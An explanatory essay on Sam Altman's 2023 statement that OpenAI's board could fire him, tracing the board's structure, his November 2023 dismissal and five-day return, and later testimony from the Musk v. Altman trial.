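# Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI's board could fire him, and his return in November 2023

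## What Altman said in June 2023, and the power he was describing

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2023 he said in a public interview that OpenAI's board could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him on 17 November 2023. Within five days he had the job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Critics have often cited the June statement together with that outcome as evidence that the board's oversight failed.

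In 2023, OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business. The charity's board, which Altman said could fire him, governed the whole organisation and answered to no shareholders.

### The exchange with Emily Chang

The Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang interviewed Altman on 22 June 2023 at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco. Bloomberg published the video as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2023). Chang told Altman that he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him.

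Altman replied, "You shouldn't." The longest printed version of his answer is by the reporter Mark Sullivan, in Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. Altman said that no one person should be trusted here and that he had no super-voting shares, which carry many votes each and which some founders use to keep control of their companies. He then said, "The board can fire me. I think that's important," and added that the governance of the technology belonged to humanity as a whole. Analytics India Magazine also printed a sentence that Sullivan left out, in which Altman said the board "over time, needs to be democratised to include all of humanity".

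Fortune (2024) placed the remark in the spring of 2023, while Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, placed it in June. June is right, because Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, covered the same summit the day it happened.

Altman was offering the board's power to fire him as a substitute for personal trust. The public has no good way to check a chief executive's character, but may not need to if other people are watching him and can dismiss him. The argument depends on those people finding out what he is doing, and on any dismissal lasting.

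Altman made much the same case elsewhere that year. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May, he said that the charity fully controlled the business, that its main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors", and that most of its directors were independent (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He added that Microsoft had put in billions of dollars but had no board seat. (OpenAI's web copy of the statement is dated 22 June, the day of the Bloomberg interview.) According to Guest and Meaker, he described the structure on his world tour as a firebreak against reckless development. He said the board could keep him in check whatever he did with Microsoft's money.

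*Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (Shin, 2023) reports that Altman, speaking in Abu Dhabi during the tour, said OpenAI would probably make decisions about superintelligence "that public market investors would view very strangely". Having no public shareholders leaves a company's board free to put safety before profit. It also means one less group can remove the chief executive, so that responsibility falls entirely to the board.

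### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they created a capped-profit company to raise the money. Under the terms published that year (OpenAI, 2019), investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first round of investors was 100 times the sum they put in. Anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the company's first legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

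The law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reproduce a warning that each OpenAI investor received to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Investors could lose all the money they put in and had no power to replace the directors. Fried and Reiter call such directors "agents without principals", meaning that they act on behalf of a cause but nobody above them can hold them to it.

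OpenAI also limited the directors' own financial interests. Only a minority of them could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman held no equity. Robison reported that Altman's only financial interest was an "immaterial" one through an earlier investment by Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he used to run. The nonprofit had no stock, so his remark about super-voting shares was true of everybody at OpenAI. He had one vote in the nonprofit's decisions, like every other director.

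### What the 2016 bylaws allowed

Bylaws that OpenAI adopted on 4 January 2016 set out the board's power in detail. OpenAI later filed them with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The charity's members elected and removed its directors, but the only members were the directors themselves, each for as long as they sat on the board. The certificate of incorporation, a month older, provides for no members, which is hard to reconcile with the bylaws, but under either document nobody outside the board had a vote. Only the members could amend the bylaws, so Altman's democratised board would have needed the votes of the sitting directors.

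Altman had both a seat on the board and a job as chief executive, and the bylaws set different procedures for ending each.

The members needed no reason or meeting to remove a director. A majority of the full membership could do it by signing a written consent, without telling the others beforehand. The board also needed no reason to dismiss an officer, but it had to hold a meeting or get every director's written agreement. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to each director by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. As a director, Altman would have received that notice.

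A majority that wanted to dismiss him without warning could get around this by first signing a consent that removed him from the board, along with any other director who would refuse to sign the next document. The signatories would then be the entire board and could dismiss him as chief executive by unanimous written agreement. This sequence is an inference from the 2016 text, but it fits the result in November 2023, when the board consisted of four people at the time OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal.

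The 2016 text may no longer have been in force by then. It capped the board at seven directors, and OpenAI had eight by March 2019, so the members had presumably amended at least that clause. The central rule seems to have survived, since a majority of directors could still add or remove board members, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article published after the dismissal.

### From nine directors to six

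Three of the eight directors in March 2019 were employees: Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The five outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

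Karnofsky left the board in 2021 and two people joined that year, bringing it to nine members. OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment of Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, in May. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also joined in 2021, according to the statement she posted on resigning (Toner, 2023).

Three of the nine directors left during 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported. Hoffman stepped down in March over conflicts with his investments, Zilis left the same month, and Hurd left in the summer to run for president. All three were independent directors, meaning they did not work for OpenAI. OpenAI replaced none of them before November.

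| Period | Employees on the board | Independent directors | Votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner, Hurd, Hoffman, Zilis | 5 of 9 |
| After March 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner, Hurd | 4 of 7 |
| After Hurd left | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 6 |

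At the start of the year, the independent directors had one more vote than they needed to remove Altman. After March, they could remove him only if all four agreed. Hurd's departure left three independents, but removal still required four votes, because four is a majority of both six and seven. The three therefore needed Brockman, Sutskever or Altman himself to vote with them.

A formal meeting gave the independents a slightly easier route. Four directors made a quorum and a majority of those present could act, so three votes were enough if exactly four directors came. But the independents would still have needed one of the executives to attend, and the other two, with 48 hours' notice, could have come and tied the vote.

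Hurd declared his candidacy on 22 June, the day of Altman's interview, but the sources don't give an exact date for his resignation from the board. The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board* puts it in June, while Bloomberg Law reported the departure on 13 July. He was most likely still a director on the morning of the interview, which would have given the independents a four-to-three majority. If he resigned when he declared, the board was already evenly split. Either way, within about three weeks of Altman citing the board as a safeguard, the independents had lost the majority that could have removed him without an insider's help.

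OpenAI's own use of the word "independent" makes the board look more independent than this. In his Senate testimony, Altman linked independence to holding no equity, and Robison reported that he had gone without a stake to preserve the board's independent majority. That reason makes sense only if a chief executive without equity can count as independent. Fried and Reiter list him in a footnote among the independent directors of the time. By that definition, four of the six directors were independent after Hurd left, but one of the four was Altman, whose independence would be of little use in a decision about whether to fire him.

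### Formal and practical power

The bylaws concern only formal power, which is what the rules and the law allow a board to do. Altman's statement was correct in that sense. Four directors could fire him, for any reason or none, and no investor could stop them or vote them out afterwards. Confino (2023), writing three days after the dismissal, attributed the board's ability to act at all to this unusual freedom from shareholders.

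A board's practical power is what it can do and make last, given how employees, investors and suppliers respond. It depends partly on the directors themselves. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a commentary on the nonprofit side of the affair, argues that even a carefully designed structure is worth nothing unless the directors carry out their duties to the charity. They need information to do so, and much of it comes from the chief executive they supervise. OpenAI's directors said they dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner wrote afterwards that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company effectively.

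Practical power also depends on people the board does not control. Fried and Reiter describe what they call the standard critique of boards like OpenAI's, which is that directors who can overrule investors on paper will give way in practice because the organisation needs fresh capital and strategic partners, and has to keep its founders and equity-holding staff content. They think such directors can also err by doing too much. OpenAI faced all of these pressures. By Fried and Reiter's account, Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49 per cent of the operating company. Altman told the Senate that Microsoft also supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI developed and ran its models. Altman was a co-founder as well as the chief executive. The 2019 restructuring had moved the charity's staff into the capped-profit company, where OpenAI could offer them something close to start-up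 equity, so the people whose work the mission depended on now had a financial stake in the company's commercial success.

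## How the dismissal was undone in five days

The fullest accounts of the dismissal come from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, who had all voted to fire Altman, testified under oath, as did Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

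### The directors' reasons

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from before the trial, he did not think it was feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures earlier in 2023 changed that because, in his view, they had weakened Altman's support, and he could supply the fourth vote himself.

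After Sutskever discussed his concerns with the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a form of disappearing email, because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, although he had suggested in the memo that the board might want to speak to some of them.

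Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, printed extracts from the other directors' depositions. McCauley agreed, as a lawyer listed them one by one, that six incidents had counted against Altman:

- He had said that a separate safety board, which reviewed new products, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had wrongly said that the legal department considered a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary.
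- He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the nonprofit board.
- He had misreported McCauley as saying that Toner should leave it.

Toner added that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said that he and Brockman had tried to move D'Angelo off the board in April 2023, in her view because D'Angelo had become more active in overseeing the company. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

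### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday 17 November the four directors announced, in a statement published by OpenAI, that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. They said that a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid" with the board and that this hindered its work. They made Murati interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit the same day.

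Altman later said that some of the directors called him on Saturday to ask whether he would discuss coming back. That weekend they also considered a merger with Anthropic, the rival that makes the chatbot Claude, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that his colleagues were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

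On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters and posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge. Murati was by then trying to rehire him, according to *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023). But that night the directors told staff that Altman would not return, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit at Microsoft. While he was out of the job, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026).

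On Monday, OpenAI's employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign. Sutskever apologised publicly and signed it too. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital worked for Altman's return, and some were considering legal action, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. The other three directors still refused to give way.

They reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new three-member board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave. Altman was back by Wednesday, although he had to accept an internal investigation into his conduct, as Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. A week later, OpenAI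 formally reinstated him and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

### Staff who could leave together

The employees who signed the letter said they might resign, and would do so "imminently" unless every director left, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* counted 738 signatures by late Monday afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times.

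A board can usually replace a chief executive and survive some resignations in protest, but OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all its researchers and engineers in a few days. Without them, the directors would have controlled a charity with little left to supervise. The employees could also find work elsewhere. They said in the letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at the new unit. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers, and other rivals were recruiting too.

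Employees' equity gave them another reason to act. Heath reported a text in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated the cost of paying employees for their shares if most of them moved to Microsoft at $25 billion without Sutskever's vested stake and $29 billion with it. Those shares would have been worth far less if the staff had left. A planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion was also at risk. Lightcap's estimate gives an idea of how much money OpenAI's staff stood to lose if the dismissal led to a collapse, though it does not show that Microsoft agreed to pay.

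Besides money and loyalty to Altman, another motive was concern that the directors' decision threatened the mission it was meant to protect. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. One person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told reporters that the directors were prepared to test the threat. In a message OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

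### Microsoft's money, computers and job offer

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so a board that fell out with Microsoft would have had to find another source of both. The directors could see this danger without Microsoft cutting off either one.

The job offer added a more immediate threat, because employees who resigned could go to work for Microsoft. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's existing technology, according to *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (O'Brien, 2023). It could have hired the people who built the models and kept using much of what they had made, leaving the nonprofit board with a legal shell. Nadella seems to have understood this. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported that he testified, "We have agency," and said Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had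 imploded.

Microsoft had its own reasons to avoid a collapse. Nadella testified that he wanted to reassure customers that their services would continue, and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. He had also let Microsoft become heavily dependent on OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he explained that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

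On the Monday, Nadella said publicly that he would support Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, reported that he also wanted changes in how OpenAI was run and told an interviewer that "surprises are bad". Microsoft, unlike the directors, could do reasonably well whichever way the dispute ended.

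McCauley and Nadella remembered his part in the talks differently. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes McCauley as recalling that he "wanted to restore things to as they had been", which the directors thought was the wrong move. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. Both may be right, since he could have made his preference clear without demanding anything, and that was probably enough while the job offer was open.

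### A dismissal without an explanation

The directors gave almost no detail beyond the phrase about candour. Staff complained in their letter that, despite many requests, the directors had "never provided any written evidence". Nadella testified that he asked board members what incidents had led to the statement and got no answer that satisfied him, and he called their handling of the affair "amateur city".

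The directors did have written evidence, Sutskever's memo. The testimony does not fully explain why they withheld it. Sutskever said he had worried about leaks, and publishing the screenshots would probably have exposed Murati as their source while she was running the company. Parts of the memo also rested on her word alone. The directors' silence left employees and investors to judge a drastic decision without knowing the case for it. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". The directors had given staff little information with which to answer that claim.

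The staff learned little about the board's thinking, and one remark they did learn of made matters worse. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply can be defended, because a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, and closing the company might sometimes serve that purpose. Sutskever said he could imagine such extreme circumstances but that OpenAI's situation was not one of them. The employees quoted Toner's remark in their letter as a reason to think the board unfit.

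Sutskever also criticized the board's preparation. He said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the directors lacked experience, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. At the trial, he said the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

### Sutskever's change of side

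Staff put growing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend, and on Monday he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He said in his deposition that he had withdrawn his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." His vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time, by Heath's account, but he testified that he had not worried about losing them. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he did not know at first of Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's employees.

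After Sutskever reversed his position, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four votes, since Altman and Brockman were gone. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, the three could have removed Sutskever as well. Altman's supporters needed two of them to change their minds to win a vote, because one would only have produced a tie.

Sutskever's reversal damaged the board's credibility. He was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist, the only remaining director who worked there, and the person who had assembled the evidence against Altman. Once he joined the demand for resignations, the other three directors had no ally on the board who worked alongside the staff, and employees could point out that one of the people who fired Altman now thought it a mistake.

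### Who chose the new directors

While the directors were negotiating Altman's return on 21 November, he was exchanging texts about their possible successors with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The court released an unredacted version of the thread during the trial, and GeekWire published the names.

The group discussed 14 people, according to WIRED. Nadella objected to two candidates: Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. His suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety, Nadella said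 he did not think safety had been the problem and that the board needed more maturity.

By that evening Altman was proposing the three-person board that OpenAI later announced. Smith thought Summers was "too risky". Altman was unhappy with the arrangement but said he wanted to save the company, and he asked the others, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

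Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the nonprofit's new directors, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The texts support part of each account. Altman wanted Microsoft's consent, and neither person Nadella opposed joined the new board. But Summers joined despite Smith's objection, and Nadella had not suggested any of the three directors in the final agreement.

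Altman's influence is easier to see than Microsoft's. McCauley testified that Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the dismissal, and she doubted that Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. She recalled that Taylor had told D'Angelo that he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. The staff letter had also suggested Taylor. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

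Altman did not get everything he wanted. He returned without his board seat, while D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, remained a director. These terms suggest that the old directors still had bargaining power, because no employee, investor or supplier could legally overrule them or appoint their successors. Sutskever confirmed under oath that the board itself agreed to resign and restore Altman. In a message on 29 November, Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working with him on the solution.

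## Whether the return showed that oversight had failed

In a November 2023 WIRED article, Guest and Meaker paired Altman's June statement with a reply from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about threats to human survival. Ord replied that "they couldn't fire him".

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had reached much the same view on 19 November, before the negotiations ended. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus*, reported his argument together with the June statement. Marcus wrote that the tail "appears to have wagged the dog", because employees and investors with a financial interest had set about undoing the decision of a board that had none and was meant to look out for humanity.

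Put in steps, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. Altman said people need not trust him personally, because the board could fire him.
2. The board fired him, saying that it could not rely on what he told it.
3. People with money at stake forced the board to take him back.
4. The board therefore could not hold him to anything those people opposed, and the safeguard did not bind him.

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* calls the nonprofit "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". "Entirely" is too strong, since the directors got an investigation, kept Altman off the new board and left D'Angelo on it.

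The third step is the most open to dispute. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman pointed out that a mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth. Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*, reports that Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said there that staff pressed for his return because they thought it was right. But employees would have lost their equity only if they had carried out the threat, and its success protected that equity. The letter is therefore weak evidence about their motives. Marcus's argument depends on the motive being money, because his complaint is that profit overrode the mission. Ord's point holds whatever the motive was, since a board that cannot make a dismissal last has the same problem either way.

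Critics have drawn three conclusions from the episode, each of which depends on different evidence: that Altman's statement was false, that it was true only in law, and that he misled people about how much protection they had.

### Whether the statement was false

Taken literally, Altman's statement was true, since the board did fire him. When his earlier remark came up at Davos, he made the same point. "The board did that," he said, adding that it "did have all of the power there". By his account, he was confused and surprised but accepted that "this is the structure", and he did not think of returning until some directors called him the next morning.

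He gave a longer version two months later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. By Friday night he was looking forward to running a small research effort elsewhere. OpenAI's executives told him that evening they would fight the decision.

"All of the power" is a fair description of Friday afternoon, but it fits poorly with what happened by Tuesday and with Makanju's explanation in the same conversation. If the board had held all the power, pressure from employees could not have decided the matter.

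At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, Altman testified under questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer, William Savitt, that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new directors. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported his answer with the word "technically". His account agrees with Sutskever's testimony that the board consented to the deal, and with a letter in The Economist in which Taylor and Summers wrote that the former board had asked them to serve.

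However, the directors were acting on terms that Altman had helped to set. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed him about his conditions for returning, which included the departure of the old board. Altman had already told Fridman that he needed new directors to come back, though he said that Summers was the old directors' idea. The board took every formal step in his return, which rebuts the charge that his claim was false. But Altman was able to make the board's replacement a condition, so those steps don't show that the board could have done anything else.

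### True in law but not in practice

Altman has largely conceded this version of the charge. In March 2024, Fridman asked him whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first, much as Emily Chang had nine months earlier. Altman began with a similar answer, that no one person should have total control of OpenAI or AGI and that the company needed robust governance. But this time he did not offer the board's power to fire him as reassurance. He said the board had had "the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure".

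Altman also said that the affair made it harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board could simply fire him. He thought the board's decision was a bad one but did not fight it at first. Later he "clearly did fight it". He did not concede that he had acted wrongly, and told Fridman that he could "completely defend the specifics".

Molo played the clip to the jury. Luciano-Adams described it as an apparent acknowledgement that Altman had de facto control over the board, but Altman's words do not go that far. A chief executive whom the directors cannot remove does not necessarily control their votes, and three of these directors resisted him for four days.

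The January and March answers are compatible if the first describes the rules and the second the result. The March answer is more useful for judging the safeguard, because a dismissal that lasts five days gives people little reassurance.

The reason the legal power failed is less clear. Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune journalist whose analysis Marcus shared, blamed OpenAI's structure, which he called "basically a time bomb". He argued that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft had in effect given Microsoft control, though no governance document recorded this. If Kahn is right, more capable directors would probably have failed to keep Altman out too.

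### Whether the board used a real power badly

Other observers thought the board had enough power and wasted it. Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's approach to governance was a mess, whether or not the directors had been right to fire Altman. *The future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity*, a commentary from the Swiss business school IMD, described "an air of desperate amateurishness" in how Altman was fired, replaced by two interim chief executives in turn, and rehired.

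The main evidence for this reading comes from the law firm WilmerHale's investigation, which Altman had accepted as a condition of his return. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. The directors expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA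 Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

The summary should be treated with some caution because Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman, chose the firm and oversaw its review, as OpenAI had announced in December. After receiving the findings, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat. But a review written only to please the new board would probably not have said that the old board acted in good faith. WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' decision and their reasons for it. That confirms why they acted, but doesn't establish whether Altman had in fact been less than candid.

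WilmerHale's conclusion that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security looks hard to reconcile with McCauley's later deposition, since three of the six incidents she confirmed involved safety reviews. The likely explanation is that the directors were objecting to what Altman had told them, or failed to tell them, about the reviews, and did not think a particular product was dangerous. But the distinction is thin, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't find out whether a safety review took place.

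Altman also blamed inexperience. He told Fridman that the old directors were generally well-meaning, but that few had much board experience and that people make worse decisions under time pressure. He said of the seats left empty in 2023 that "we couldn't agree on who to add". That "we" includes him, so he shares some responsibility for the small, divided board whose inexperience he blamed.

The directors' silence clearly made the reversal easier, and a permanent successor would have given staff someone else to follow. But the directors acted quickly and secretly because Sutskever feared that Altman would find a way to stop them. A full inquiry, with a hearing for Altman and advance notice to Microsoft, would have given the people who later reversed the decision several weeks to prevent it. A board confident of its practical power could have followed the slower procedure.

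So WilmerHale's findings do not cleanly separate the two explanations. They show that the directors made serious mistakes, some of them probably because they were weak. WilmerHale's summary does not address whether a well-prepared dismissal would have lasted.

Some critics thought the directors had too much power. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas found it alarming that four people could decide the fate of such a company and explain themselves only in the vaguest terms. In their view, oversight had already failed on the Friday, when the board fired Altman. Altman made a similar complaint to Fridman, saying that nonprofit directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves" and that he would like OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole. Neither complaint includes a way to make a dismissal last, though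 a board with a wider mandate might find it easier to defend one.

### What Altman could have done instead

The outcome depended on Altman's choices as well as on OpenAI's structure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made this point in his newsletter, thezvi, after listening to the Fridman interview. Altman had said there were times that weekend when he thought the affair would be one of the worst things ever to happen for AI safety. Mowshowitz asked why, if Altman believed that, he had not backed Murati and a search for an outside chief executive, urged everyone to accept Shear while the two sides worked things out, or come straight back while they looked for new directors. He took Altman's remark as a confession that he had been willing to risk safety to keep power.

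Altman's answer, in effect, is that others prompted his return. The executives decided to fight before he did, and the directors themselves raised the subject of his return. He told Fridman that he did not want to go back at first but changed his mind because he cared about OpenAI's staff and partners. It is also unclear whether backing Murati would have worked, since she was trying to rehire him by Sunday.

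Shear is the better example for Mowshowitz. Altman was the only person whose public support for a successor might have persuaded the staff to stay, and he never gave it. But the objection exposes a weakness in the safeguard that has little to do with Microsoft or share prices. OpenAI's board seems to have needed Altman's cooperation to make its decision hold, and the public most needs to rely on a board's power of dismissal when a chief executive is unwilling to go.

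### Whether Altman misled people

Even if Altman's answer was true, it could mislead. Chang had asked why people should trust him, so listeners could reasonably take his answer to mean that the board could remove him for good. He did not mention that the staff might leave with him or that the company depended on Microsoft. People who relied on his answer therefore had less protection than they thought.

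It is much harder to show that Altman knew this in June 2023. He told Fridman that on the Friday he was fired, it had not occurred to him that anyone would reverse the decision. This account suits his interests, but if it is accurate, he too had overestimated the board's practical power.

Toner's allegations are stronger grounds for saying that he misled people knowingly. She said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had for years made it hard for the directors to do their job by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes "outright lying to the board". She said they took so long to act because he had an innocent-sounding explanation each time (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If she is right, Altman was assuring the public that the board could check him while withholding the information it needed to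 do so, and that would have been misleading even if the dismissal had lasted.

Altman denied this under oath. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the jury, and he said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. WilmerHale's summary confirms that the directors had lost trust in him, but it does not include a finding on whether he had lied to them. The evidence supports the milder charge that he overstated the protection. The claim that he did so knowingly rests on testimony he disputes.

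Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in 2024 that if any company could have governed itself safely while building advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI. They wrote that their experience there had convinced them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the two former directors' account of events.

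The essay's general conclusion is also hard to draw from Toner's main explanation for the board's troubles, which was one man's dishonesty, because an honest chief executive at another company might cause no such trouble. The conclusion rests more on how employees and investors responded, since any AI company that pays its staff in shares and depends on outside money could face the same response. But this is still a single case, and the board also made mistakes.

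Others had already used the affair to argue for regulation, including Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's AI law. Altman agreed at least in principle, telling Fridman that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to "put rules of the road in place". Although Marcus, Toner and Altman disagree about almost everything else in the story, by mid-2024 none of them still described OpenAI's board as sufficient protection.

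Ord thought that if the board was powerless, it was good for people to find out. Altman told Fridman he was glad the crisis had come relatively early, because he expected harder ones as AGI approached and thought OpenAI had become more resilient. Mowshowitz noted that this was resilience from Altman's perspective, and that it might be the opposite from other perspectives. Having learned to survive a boardroom crisis, OpenAI may also be harder for its next board to control.

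### What the jury decided

*Musk v. Altman* did not settle these questions, although the jury heard from most of the people involved. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of taking $38 million in donations from him for a charity and then turning the charity into a business for their own benefit. At trial, he claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of both men. Molo also challenged OpenAI's position that its nonprofit board controlled the business, which is how the Fridman clip came before the jury.

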